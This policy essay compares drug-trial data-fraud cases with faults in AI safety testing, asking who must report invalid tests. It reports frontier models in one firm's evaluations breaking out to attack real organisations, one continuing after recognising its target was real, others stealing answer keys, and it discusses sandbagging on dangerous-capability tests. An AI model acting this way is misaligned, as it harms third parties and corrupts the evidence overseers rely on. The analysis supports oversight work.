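Developers have also made promises that go beyond the law. Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist.

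All four developers whose models broke out of Irregular's tests are on that list, but Irregular is not. An auditor could help by asking how a developer learns of faults at its contractors. The deadlines concern safety teams, auditors and internal controls, not incident reporting.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, deals more directly with incidents. Its signatories promise to share alerts about serious ones, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A working alert system could be valuable, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. But the Call sets no deadline for an alert. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta, half of the developers affected by the fault at Irregular, did not.

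## Who must report that test results cannot be trusted

The AI incident laws deal mainly with harm, stolen model weights and loss of control. They generally don't cover a safety test that gave a wrong result. Drug regulators have long dealt with wrong results. In one of their worst cases, involving the antibiotic Ketek, a sponsor, a contract research organisation and an ethics committee all had signs of bad data at the same trial site, but none of them told the regulator.

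### Falsification, error and departure from the protocol

Trial data can lose their integrity in different ways. Suppose a trial measures patients' blood pressure every week. A nurse who types 210 instead of 120 has made an error. A doctor who takes the reading two days late and records the true date has departed from the protocol. That reading is accurate, but it may not help answer the trial's question. A doctor who invents a reading for a patient who never came has fabricated data.

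The FDA treats fabrication as one kind of falsification. Its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2010) defined falsification as creating, altering, recording or omitting data so that they do not represent what actually occurred. Under this definition, a doctor who leaves out an illness that should have excluded a patient from a trial has falsified data, even if every number on the form is correct.

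It is often hard to tell from the records alone whether an error was deliberate. A wrong date on a form, for example, could be a mistake or part of a cover-up. The difference matters a great deal when deciding whether to punish someone, but less when a regulator is deciding whether a drug is safe, because the regulator can't rely on the data in either case.

Bad data may also be harder to notice than harm to a patient, and the organisation that finds it has more to lose by reporting it. A patient with liver damage knows that something is wrong, and so does the doctor, but bad data may not be apparent to either of them. A sponsor can report a side effect and still deny that its drug was the cause, but if it reports that a trial is unreliable, it may lose the evidence it needs for approval. A CRO may have to admit that its own monitors missed the problem for months.

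The FDA knew of sponsors that suspected an investigator of falsifying data and either left the data out without giving the reason or dropped the investigator without telling the agency why. This protects the sponsor's own trial, but the investigator can go on to work for someone else.

### What the monitors found in the Ketek trial

Ketek was Aventis's new antibiotic for pneumonia, bronchitis and sinusitis. The FDA's outside advisers had asked for a large safety study, so Aventis ran Study 3014, which compared Ketek with another antibiotic in about 24,000 patients. More than 1,800 doctors enrolled the patients within about three months. The CRO, PPD, monitored the trial for about $20 million, according to testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008).

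Aventis paid doctors $400 for each patient. The protocol recommended at most 50 patients per site, but Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled 407. That was more than any other investigator enrolled, and about 1% of the town's adults. Another site in Gadsden enrolled 12.

An Aventis auditor visited her office in January 2002, found problems with the consent forms and asked for closer monitoring. Enrolment in the whole trial ended on 30 January, so any fault that monitors found later could be corrected only in the paperwork.

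In February, PPD sent a team that included Ann Marie Cisneros, an experienced monitor. In the roughly 50 files she reviewed, every consent form had a discrepancy, and she believed that one signature was forged. Kirkman-Campbell had enrolled her entire staff and had registered patients within minutes of each other, sometimes when her office was closed. PPD also noticed that blood results from supposedly different patients were unusually similar, as they would be if she had split one person's sample among several names.

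On 21 February Cisneros called Copernicus, the company serving as the trial's ethics committee. She testified that its president shared her concerns but preferred to wait and see what Aventis did. The president, Sharon Hill Price, denied ever speaking to her. Copernicus eventually found a junior employee's note of the call on a shared computer drive, but nobody had passed it to the committee.

### What Aventis did with the warning

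PPD set out its concerns to Aventis in a conference call on 4 March 2002. Aventis agreed to analyse the blood results and to ask Kirkman-Campbell about the consent forms and the speed of enrolment.

It gave the analysis to a statistician, who compared the variation in her patients' blood results with that at another site and found nothing conclusive. He also checked the log of the automated telephone system that registered patients, saw that she had registered new patients 50 to 70 seconds apart, and took this to mean that she was very good at using the system. Aventis's managers accepted her explanation that she saw patients first and registered them in batches later, although the protocol did not allow this.

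The problems with the consent forms led to a series of memos recording that the doctor had been retrained. According to Douglas Loveland, an FDA criminal investigator who later examined the case, the alleged forgery was no longer discussed.

Loveland mainly criticised the standard Aventis applied. The study director told him that the company would submit the data unless it had reasonable proof of fraud. Aventis had described Kirkman-Campbell's work as "sloppy" and treated this as a reason to keep her data. Loveland replied that sloppy data are unreliable too.

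In June a PPD employee warned Aventis that another site kept changing its account of whether patients had given consent and which drug they had taken. Aventis's study manager answered that it was too late to change the database. On 23 July 2002, Aventis submitted the study to the FDA, including data from Kirkman-Campbell's patients.

### What the FDA and its advisers knew

The FDA found the problems at Kirkman-Campbell's site during a routine inspection in October 2002 and opened a criminal investigation of her that month. Aventis's own audit summary, dated 29 October, listed ten of the largest sites, all of which had significant problems that needed correcting. Aventis had audited no other sites, and it did not tell the FDA the results.

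In January 2003 Aventis presented Study 3014 to the FDA's advisory committee. Senator Chuck Grassley, who investigated the case for the Senate, testified that the company did not tell the committee about the data problems or the fraud investigation. The FDA's managers also knew of problems and did not disclose them, according to The Pump Handle (2006), a public-health blog. The committee recommended approval without this information.

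That summer Robert West, the FDA agent on the Kirkman-Campbell case, asked for inspections of every site with more than 100 patients, about 70 in all. The FDA's drug centre did not carry them out. A court convicted Kirkman-Campbell of fraud in October 2003 and later sentenced her to 57 months in prison. It also ordered her to repay Aventis, treating the company as her victim.

On 25 March 2004 the FDA's inspection division concluded that it could not vouch for the data from any site in the study. In its memo, the division found "multiple instances of fraud", according to Senator Grassley's office (*Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*). The FDA approved Ketek a week later.

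The FDA's commissioner defended the approval of Ketek before Congress by saying that the agency had discounted the results of Study 3014 before approving the drug, according to FDAnews' *Von Eschenbach Defends Agency Decisions Before House Subcommittee*. Aventis pointed to 14 other clinical trials and to the drug's use abroad. David Ross, who had been the FDA's primary reviewer for Ketek, disagreed, saying the data to establish its safety were "just not there".

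In January 2006 a medical journal reported three cases of liver damage in patients who had taken Ketek. About a year later the FDA withdrew its approval of the drug for bronchitis and sinusitis, leaving only pneumonia. Loveland recommended prosecuting Aventis, but federal prosecutors declined. They thought a conviction was very unlikely because the FDA had not relied on the study and had approved the drug while investigating Kirkman-Campbell. Loveland also conceded that he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Aventis knew the data were false when it submitted them. In October 2007 the company received a warning letter.

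### The report that nobody owned

The crucial gap is between PPD's call on 4 March and the submission on 23 July. PPD's chief executive, Fred Eshelman, testified that the contract required his company to report non-compliant investigators to Aventis, which it did. Aventis had kept the job of communicating with the FDA. PPD had no duty to call the agency, though it was probably free to do so, subject to confidentiality.

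Aventis had no clear duty to report either, even though a sponsor keeps any obligation it does not transfer. Under the US regulation, a sponsor had to bring a non-compliant investigator into compliance or end the investigator's part in the trial, and it had to tell the FDA only if it ended the investigator's part. The duty to report therefore depended on what the sponsor did about the investigator, not on whether the data could be trusted. Aventis reported two other investigators, who had refused to cooperate, but not Kirkman-Campbell, who signed the memos.

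A congressman asked Loveland whether Aventis had been obliged to report its suspicions. Loveland said he "couldn't find an absolute written statutory obligation", but he thought common sense should have been reason enough to report them.

Copernicus, the ethics committee, had the clearest duty to report, because ethics committees must report serious or continuing non-compliance to the FDA. Price accepted that it would probably have done so if it had seen the note of Cisneros's call. Copernicus did receive 83 memos about protocol violations at the site, but they arrived three months after the site had closed, and its policy was not to review them.

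The companies maintain that they acted honestly. Sanofi-Aventis, as the merged company was then called, told the trade magazine MM&M that it had been "unaware at the time" that the irregularities reflected fraud. Paul Chew, its head of US research, testified that Aventis had made more than 165 calls to the site. He added that Aventis had not interviewed patients, whereas FDA agents could do so and learn that many did not know they were in a trial. Eshelman said the two companies had disagreed somewhat about whether the problems amounted to fraud, and that he would have phoned someone senior at Aventis if he had known the details.

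This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Aventis knowingly submitted false data, but it does little to justify the company's silence, because Aventis had ample evidence that the data might be unreliable. Chew himself said he wished Aventis had called the FDA.

### The FDA's 45-day proposal

In February 2010 the FDA proposed a rule that would have filled much of this gap. The agency traced the idea to cases in the 1990s, including an investigator whose falsified data appeared in 91 applications from 47 sponsors. A sponsor would have had to report within 45 days of becoming aware of information that anyone "has, or may have," falsified data in its studies. The duty would have continued after the study ended and after the product was approved.

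The sponsor would not have had to prove falsification or intent. The FDA set no minimum amount of evidence, because weak reports from several sponsors might together justify an investigation. It excluded honest errors, partly because inspections and monitoring were more likely to catch them and reports of every typing mistake could overwhelm its staff.

If the rule had applied to Ketek, and the 45 days had started with the call on 4 March, Aventis would have had to report by 18 April 2002. That was three months before it submitted the study and six months before the FDA's inspection. Aventis would have struggled to call the problems sloppiness, because the FDA's examples of falsification included forging a signature on a consent form and attributing a specimen to the wrong patient.

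Industry objected to the lack of a threshold. The biotechnology trade association BIO supported the aim in its *FDA* comments, but called the proposal broad and vague and worried about the timing. FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Rule Requires Sponsors to Report Suspected Falsification of Data to FDA* argued that falsification is not always obvious, even to an auditor. The FDA would judge with hindsight a sponsor that had 45 days to resolve anything unusual or face a penalty.

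The objection has some force, since a sponsor should not have to name a doctor to the authorities merely because two patients had similar blood results. But the FDA could have addressed it by requiring reasonable grounds for suspicion, as European regulators do for serious breaches. Its proposal invited comments on such a standard, which PPD's findings would easily have met.

The proposal had two other weaknesses. It put the duty only on sponsors, so PPD could still have stayed silent after telling Aventis. It also covered only falsification, so a sponsor would not have had to report a site that was extremely careless. The rule never took effect. SRA's *US FDA proposes rule for sponsors to report falsified data* links to a later headline, about data problems with the gene therapy Zolgensma, that describes the rule as withdrawn.

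### What makes an AI test invalid

An AI test can produce an untrustworthy result even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a practice server but enters the wrong address. Any model would fail, but if nobody checks the set-up, the failure looks like evidence that the model is safe. In Irregular's tests, the fault instead led models to attack real companies rather than the exercise, so their scores could not reliably measure how well they would have done on it.

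A leaked answer key makes a model look more capable than it is, whether the model saw the answers in training or finds them during the test. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were trying to pass their test with stolen answers. A high score obtained that way would be poor evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure, although the theft would be alarming in itself.

Lowered effort is harder to detect. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, but it might also do badly because the evaluator gave it too little time or poor tools. Both causes produce an ordinary low score, which is the result a developer hopes for.

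In all of these cases the records can be accurate. A transcript of a sandbagging model, for example, accurately records what the model did, but the conclusion that the model can't do the task is wrong. A duty modelled on the FDA's 2010 proposal would therefore not cover most invalid AI tests. The European rule on serious breaches is a better starting point because it covers breaches likely to make the results unreliable, whatever anyone intended.

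Developers also have more reason to report a faulty test that makes a model look dangerous than one that makes it look safe, because correcting the second kind of error could delay a release or call a past one into question. Voluntary corrections are therefore likely to be less common for errors that make a model look safe, which matter more for safety.

### Who corrects a published finding

In September 2026 Anthropic, which developed Claude, corrected its July account of the Irregular incidents. It added the fourth incident and withdrew its confident statements about what Claude had believed. Anthropic's employees found both mistakes, and the company announced them.

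The case is informative even though these findings were about incidents rather than scores on a safety test. Anthropic deserves credit for making both corrections, since each made it look worse. But an outsider could hardly have made either, because the evidence was in transcripts that Anthropic held.

Developers publish most of their test results in a system card, a safety report that accompanies a new model. None of the three state AI laws expressly requires a developer to correct a system card after discovering that a test behind it was invalid. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption would usually cover an honest mistake at the time of publication. It is less clear whether the developer may leave the mistake uncorrected after discovering it.

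The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to a duty. Its signatories promise to update the risk report they give the AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because an assessment was materially inaccurate. But the update goes to a regulator, so readers of the original system card may not see a correction.

Suppose an evaluator tests in March whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the developer releases the model in April partly because it scored low. In May, the evaluator discovers that the test marked correct answers as wrong. The state laws do not require the evaluator to tell anyone. Its contract may require it to tell the developer, and may also forbid it to tell anyone else. The developer must then decide whether to repeat the test, restrict the model or amend the system card. If it does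 none of these, the public will still see the incorrect March result.

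## When one testing firm's fault affects many clients

The Ketek case involved one sponsor, one contractor and one doctor's data. But a testing firm usually has many clients, so a fault in its equipment, staff or methods can affect several of them at once.

Duties that run only between a client and its contractor work badly when one fault affects many clients. Suppose a laboratory's freezer fails and spoils blood samples from ten companies' trials. One company notices odd results, complains, and gets a repeat test. It has no duty to warn the other nine, and it probably doesn't know who they are, because laboratories tend to keep their client lists confidential. Each of the nine sees only its own results, which may look normal.

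The laboratory could warn all ten clients, and must do so if each contract requires it to report incidents. But it would first have to realise that the complaint concerns more than one client, and then admit the same failure ten times. Apart from the laboratory, only a regulator that hears about all ten trials could connect the cases.

Rare faults are even harder for a single client to see. Irregular reported in its August postmortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Suppose the rate was exactly 1 in 10,000, and each of four developers had 5,000 independent runs. Each developer would have about a 39% chance of at least one incident in its own transcripts (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰), compared with about 86% for all 20,000 runs together. Somebody still has to read the right transcript, but a party that can search all four sets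 is much more likely to have an incident to find.

### Industrial Bio-Test and the laboratory rules

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested chemicals for toxicity by feeding them to rats and mice. *Faking It*, a 1983 magazine investigation by the journalist Schneider, cited an estimate that IBT had run 35 to 40% of the country's toxicology tests. Its clients had used more than 10,000 of its studies to register products in the United States, including 325 insecticides and herbicides.

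The same few people worked on different clients' studies. Philip Smith, a young technician, told a grand jury that he had written up studies for Chemagro, a pesticide maker, and Syntex, which was developing the arthritis drug naproxen. Chemagro's mouse study should have lasted 18 months, but IBT killed the mice after 14. Smith could find no blood or urine data for Syntex's rats after the fifteenth month.

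In 1973 a Canadian regulator became suspicious of the Chemagro results and asked for complete records of the animals' deaths. Chemagro passed this reasonable request to its contractor, and Smith testified that he spent months inventing the records. Chemagro received a false answer, and it had no way of knowing that Syntex's study had similar problems.

FDA investigators uncovered the fraud in 1976. That year, the FDA told Syntex that the company's study had ended early. By January 1977, according to papers from a U.S. Senate hearing, the FDA had given notice that it might withdraw its approval of naproxen and was reviewing Syntex's reply. But Chemagro didn't learn until the summer of 1977 that its own study had also ended early.

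A third client, Monsanto, may have been part of the problem. Paul Wright, a Monsanto toxicologist, moved to IBT in 1971, supervised most of its work on a Monsanto antibacterial called TCC, and returned to Monsanto 18 months later. Prosecutors alleged that after his return he wrote parts of IBT's final report and pressed an IBT scientist to drop a finding that TCC damaged rats' testicles. A court convicted Wright and two IBT managers of fraud in 1983. Requiring the laboratory to report problems to its client would have achieved little here.

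It took years to work out which studies were still reliable. From late 1979, American, Canadian and Swedish scientists audited IBT's work and declared most of it invalid. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually shifted the burden to the pesticide companies. In an April 1982 letter, described in a later EPA review, the agency told them it would presume that any study they had chosen not to audit needed replacing. It also stopped searching for other studies that might fill the gap, and left companies to argue that no replacement was necessary.

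Other countries had to check which of their own pesticides relied on IBT's studies. Canada reviewed 113 pesticides and banned six. In Britain, a minister told Parliament that only one pesticide on sale had depended in part on IBT's long-term studies, and that the company had supplied replacement data (Hansard (1984)).

The lasting result was Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for how laboratories run safety studies and keep records. A wider FDA survey had found that the problems weren't confined to IBT, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*. The FDA's rules took effect in June 1979, and the EPA (1983) followed with its own standards for pesticides and toxic substances.

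These rules apply to the laboratory itself, so they protect all its clients at once. They require a quality assurance unit, separate from the staff who run a study, to check the work. That check can also fail. The FDA recently sent a warning letter to Jiangsu Kerbio, a Chinese test laboratory. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports that the laboratory had records of the unit auditing the raw data for only three of 63 studies from 2023 and 2024, although according to the final reports it had reviewed everything. The unit had also missed impossible timestamps. A client who trusted the unit's signature would have had no reason to look further.

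### Cetero and the list of clients

Cetero Research's laboratory in Houston analysed samples from drug studies. On 3 May 2010 three FDA agents arrived to investigate a former employee's allegation that the firm had tampered with records and manipulated data. The lead agent had been there many times over the previous decade for routine inspections, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*.

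The strongest evidence came from comparing the laboratory's records with the building's key-card data. According to the FDA inspection record, in at least 1,900 instances between April 2005 and June 2009, the technician named for the work had arrived only after it supposedly began. Cetero could have made this comparison at any time, but a sponsor who received only the results could not.

Cetero Research said in a public statement that it told the FDA about the problem in June 2009 and sent regular updates during an 18-month internal investigation, but received no response. The FDA's record also dates the first report of the allegations to June 2009. According to CenterWatch's *Cetero says FDA's actions 'difficult to understand'*, an executive blamed six chemists and said the investigation had covered 1,780 studies.

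The FDA did not announce its findings until 26 July 2011, about two years after that first report. If Cetero's account is right, the firm did much of what a reporting rule would require, but its clients' studies were still in doubt. A duty to report to a regulator is much less useful if the regulator has no deadline for warning the other people affected.

The FDA then gave Cetero 15 working days to list all its FDA-related studies from the period and name the sponsor of each, according to Science & Enterprise (2011). No client could have required such a list. The agency also notified drug companies directly. According to the FDA notice, each sponsor had to work out how the findings affected its own studies.

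The remedy depended on a study's date. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, companies had to repeat or completely reanalyse studies from before 29 February 2008, while an outside auditor could check those from March 2008 to August 2009. This was a sensible compromise, because repeating every study would have been expensive and would have exposed more volunteers to the drugs, while asking each sponsor whether its own results looked odd would have missed most of the problems.

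About 100 drugs were affected, according to ProPublica's *Six Drugs the FDA Doesn't Want You to Know*. The FDA would not name them, saying the names were confidential commercial information. Confidentiality had kept Cetero's clients from identifying one another before the investigation, and to some extent it still did afterwards.

### How the EU reviews every medicine tested at one site

A company that wants to sell a generic medicine usually has to show that the medicine delivers as much of the active substance to the blood, and as quickly, as the original. Many companies hire CROs to run these bioequivalence studies, so hundreds of medicines may depend on studies done at one site.

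In 2014 the French medicines agency inspected the Indian CRO GVK Biosciences' site in Hyderabad and found falsified electrocardiograms (heart tracings) in the nine studies it examined. Tracings that should have come from several volunteers appeared to come from one person, and the agency alleged that at least ten employees were involved, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *GVK is 'respectful' of EMA recommendation and is working with customers* (2015).

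The European Medicines Agency came to doubt everything the site had produced, even though nine studies are a small sample and a copied heart tracing does not by itself make a measurement of drug levels wrong. Outsourcing-Pharma's *EMA re-confirms drug suspensions due to faulty trial data from GVK Biosciences* (2015) quotes the agency's reasoning that the manipulation had been systematic, had lasted at least five years and had involved many staff. People who routinely copied one kind of record might well have falsified others.

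The EU has a procedure for following up such a finding, called a referral. It works in several steps:

1. A national regulator that finds serious problems at a site asks the European Medicines Agency for a review. In the GVK and Synapse cases the request followed an inspection. The legal basis for the Synapse review was Article 31 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on human medicines.
2. The agency's committee for human medicines identifies the products that relied on the site's studies, including those still awaiting approval.
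3. For each product, the committee looks for adequate data from another source. If it finds them, the medicine can stay on the market. If not, the committee recommends suspending the medicine, or refusing approval if it is not yet on sale.
4. Companies can ask the committee to re-examine its opinion.
5. The European Commission makes the final decision, and national authorities carry it out. They can delay suspending a medicine that patients critically need.

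In the GVK case, the committee reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines. It found enough other data for over 300 and recommended suspending around 700, according to GaBI Online's *EMA recommends suspending generics from GVK Bio*. Companies had 12 months to supply new data for critical medicines (European Medicines Agency's *GVK Biosciences*). Companies responsible for seven of the medicines asked for a re-examination, but the European Medicines Agency confirmed its recommendation in May 2015.

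The clients learned about the problems at GVK from several authorities. France raised concerns publicly in September 2014. Germany suspended some products in December, so a company selling there could be affected a month before the EU-wide recommendation came in January 2015.

A similar review, covering more than 400 medicines, followed a Spanish inspection of Synapse Labs, a CRO in Pune, India. Inspectors found irregularities in the firm's data, documentation and computer systems, according to *EMA recommends Suspension of Medicines following GCP Inspection of a CRO*. Spain requested the review in July 2023, and the committee gave its opinion on 15 December, according to the European Medicines Agency. The committee confirmed that opinion on 21 March 2024 (BfArM, *Start of a review concerning the conduct of studies at Synapse Labs*, 2024). On 24 May the European Commission (2024) asked member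 states to suspend the medicines on its list.

The review took about ten months from request to decision, which is fast for hundreds of products but would be far too slow for an urgent danger.

Referrals put the burden of proof on the clients. A company cannot keep its medicine on the market just because nobody has found a fault in its own study. Inspectors cannot recheck every old record, and records that look clean may be falsified. The medicine's seller is also better placed than the regulator to commission another study. The burden may still seem unfair to a company that chose its CRO carefully, particularly as the European Medicines Agency had no evidence that any GVK-tested medicine was harmful or ineffective.

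An AI regulator could borrow the procedure without adopting the same degree of suspicion. After a fault is found at a testing firm, it could require each developer to list the safety conclusions that relied on the firm's tests, and to repeat the tests behind any conclusion that lacks other support. Deliberate falsification by many staff justifies doubting all of a site's work, but a wrong network setting is much weaker evidence of dishonesty, so the review could reasonably be limited to the runs that used that setting.

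### Who found these faults

Government inspectors exposed the problems at IBT, GVK and Synapse. A former employee's allegation brought the FDA to Cetero, although Cetero says it had already reported the matter. No client is reported to have found the fault in any of the four cases, even though IBT's and GVK's clients had years to do so.

These cases are evidence against relying on clients' oversight or firms' self-reports, but they are not a fair sample. If a laboratory finds a fault early, tells its clients and repeats the tests, the case is unlikely to reach a newspaper or a criminal trial. Self-reporting may work well for ordinary mistakes and still fail where the firm's own managers are responsible. Inspections have limits too. Years of routine visits to Cetero apparently did not expose the false records, whereas the employee knew what to look for.

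In the Irregular case, a client, Anthropic, found the fault, and Irregular told the other developers. Irregular also told OpenAI that other labs had had related incidents in the same testing environment. But no authority collected the reports. On 7 August, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) was still asking Meta whether it had notified any federal agency, and when. Her letter could obtain Meta's part of the story at most, and Google's part was still secret. The other developers learned of the fault because Anthropic looked and Irregular passed the news on, which a firm like IBT would not have done.

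### Does one cause mean one incident?

Irregular argued in its August post that the later disclosures all concerned the issue Anthropic had first made public, and were "not materially separate incidents". This argument has some merit, because one repair could protect every client. EconoTimes reported that Irregular's chief executive said the firm had corrected the configuration the same day. Four separate reports with no common reference would also make it look as if four companies had each made their own mistake.

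However, it isn't clear what the single cause was. Irregular wrote that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", in which a fictional company's name matched a real domain. But Anthropic said that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The PyPI upload began with a made-up company's instructions to install software that did not exist. In another incident, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one. Renaming the fictional company would not have prevented either incident. The open internet connection is a more likely common cause, and Irregular also attributed most of the issues to internet access in its post.

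A single cause can produce several reportable incidents. When a drug damages ten patients' livers, the sponsor must report each qualifying case separately, then consider the cases together to learn more about the drug. Each patient needs care, and the differences between cases may show who is most at risk.

The models in the AI tests also behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while Anthropic's research model stopped. Irregular wrote that the main incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model, because most frontier models could have exploited such a poorly protected site. That is a reasonable point about the models' hacking ability, but it doesn't address whether they stopped. A single report on the network setting would leave out that difference.

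Public databases do not count these incidents in a consistent way. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in one entry, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) covers Meta's case again by itself. Adding up the OECD's entries therefore counts Meta twice. The AI Incident Database, a separate project, lists the Meta case as incident 1649 (AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1*).

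The choice of unit determines what a report contains.

| Unit | Number in the Irregular case | What a report would show | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | One, if the cause is the open connection | The fault, how long it lasted and which clients it affected | What each model did and what each victim lost |
| Client | Four developers | How each developer's models behaved and how it responded | The link between the four, and the number of break-ins at each |
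| Victim | Unknown | What the models reached or took at each organisation | Runs that reached the internet but harmed nobody |

Counting by victim is difficult because several developers' models may have intruded on the same organisation. Irregular's post describes different models targeting the same real domain, and says that this incident involved "a few" of its customers. The organisation would count as one victim, but it would need to hear about every intrusion to work out what had been taken and which passwords to change. If only one developer notified it, it could think that it had dealt with the whole problem.

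How incidents are counted can also decide whether they meet a legal threshold. Suppose a fault at a testing firm leads four developers' models to cause $300 million of property damage each. Under a rule that applies only above $1 billion in a single incident, the damage qualifies if counted by cause, as one $1.2 billion incident, but not if counted by client, as four separate incidents. Applying Irregular's argument would increase the reporting burden here, whereas in the actual case it made the later disclosures seem redundant.

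It may also have made a missing disclosure harder to notice. Irregular wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but later in the post referred to "some of the relevant parties". Google did not comment publicly until September. A reader in August could easily have concluded from the first phrase that every affected developer had come forward.

A better record would give the fault one number, with a separate entry under it for each developer and each victim. If Google's break-ins were discovered after Anthropic's, they would need a new entry with its own deadline, not only an amendment to someone else's report. The developers could not assign the common number because none of them knows all the testing firm's clients. The firm would have to supply a client list, as Cetero did for the FDA, and someone else would have to check that it was complete.

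## Who tells the public and the people affected

A report to a client or a regulator may never reach the people it concerns. Affected people need to know what happened to them and what they can do about it. Other professionals, such as doctors who use the same drug or developers who use the same testing firm, need enough technical detail to check their own work. The public needs enough information to judge whether the companies are behaving responsibly.

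One announcement rarely serves all three audiences. In its July post, Anthropic told the public a good deal about the malicious PyPI package but didn't name it, so someone whose computer had installed it could not have learned from the post that they were affected.

### How medicine informs participants, doctors and the public

The investigator tells trial participants about new dangers, because the sponsor usually knows participants only by a code and can't contact them itself. Where appropriate, US consent forms should promise that participants will be told about such dangers. This works because each participant has a doctor who knows their name and can answer questions.

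Doctors outside the trial and the public depend mostly on publication. Under US law, sponsors must register many trials in the public database ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* says they must also post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, which is roughly when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law does not cover phase 1 drug trials, which are usually the first in humans.

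Registration lets anyone see that a drug trial took place and that its results are missing. AI testing has no such register, so an outsider can't tell whether a developer has left out a test.

Many sponsors break the rule. The FDA estimated in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under it had no results in the database. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial transparency, reports in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* that an independent tracking tool puts the figure at 21.5%. The group blames the gap between the estimates on a badly written law, which forces the FDA to study each trial's files to decide whether the law applies. Results that do appear are often late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded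 the one-year limit.

The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but RAPS found no fines in the past five years, and TranspariMED says the agency has never imposed one. In March 2026 the FDA instead sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. TranspariMED, which had suggested the reminders, expects them to bring out hundreds of missing results. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thinks the agency should start fining people. In October the FDA sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

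The rule has produced 70 to 80% of the results without any fines, so it has not failed. But the missing results are unlikely to be a random sample, since the FDA says companies often fail to disclose negative ones.

### Contracts that control publication

Drug sponsors also influence publication through their contracts with investigators. A typical contract lets the sponsor read a paper before submission, remove confidential information and hold the paper back while it applies for a patent. It may also stop one site from publishing before the combined results are out. That can be reasonable, because a dozen patients at one hospital may give a misleading picture. But these clauses can also help a sponsor delay bad news.

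US law limits this control in two ways. Whoever posts the results must state whether an agreement restricts the principal investigator from discussing or publishing them. A sponsor can make the principal investigator responsible for posting results only if the investigator controls the data and has the right to publish.

Confidentiality agreements are a broader obstacle because they can cover anything a contractor's staff see at work. American trade-secret law allows people, including individual contractors and consultants, to reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. This exception does not let them reveal it to warn a patient, a hacked company or a newspaper.

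### The Ventavia case

In September 2020 Brook Jackson took a senior job at Ventavia Research Group, a Texas company that ran three sites in the trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Over about two weeks she raised several concerns with her managers. On 25 September she emailed a complaint to the FDA, and Ventavia dismissed her the same day.

The public heard about it 13 months later, when the BMJ, a medical journal, published her account in November 2021. She alleged that Ventavia had falsified data, revealed which patients were getting the vaccine, used poorly trained vaccinators and been slow to follow up adverse events. The BMJ also reported that the FDA had inspected nine of the trial's 153 sites, none of them Ventavia's.

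Ventavia said the allegations had proved unsubstantiated. Pfizer said it had investigated a complaint about Ventavia and found nothing that would invalidate the trial's data. The FDA said it had full confidence in the data behind the vaccine. Ventavia had enrolled about 1,000 of some 44,000 participants, so the main result would probably have held without its data, but that would not have helped any participant whose side effects nobody had followed up.

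Jackson sued Ventavia, Pfizer and ICON, which was the CRO in the ceftobiprole case and also worked on this trial. She sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. Such lawsuits begin under seal, so the public could not read hers at first.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas dismissed the first version of Brook Jackson's case in 2023 (*Order and Opinion Granting Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*). Jackson revised her complaint, but the government intervened to have it dismissed, and the court agreed in August 2024 (Reiss, 2024, *Court dismisses Brook Jackson COVID vaccine research lawsuit*). The government argued that her attack on the trial's scientific integrity conflicted with public health policy, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Feds' Toss Of Relator's Pfizer Vaccine Suit*.

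A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Brook Jackson's lawsuit in November 2026. According to *Brook Jackson COVID vaccine trial fraud claim dismissal upheld* (Reiss, 2026), the court held that the alleged violations of trial rules did not amount to fraud against the government. It also rejected her retaliation claim because she had not shown that she was reporting that kind of fraud or that Ventavia knew she was. Jackson can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

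These rulings did not decide whether Jackson's account of the sites was accurate, but they show how narrow whistleblower protection can be. She complained about patient safety and data quality, while the law she relied on protects people who try to stop fraud against the government.

### What an AI evaluator may publish

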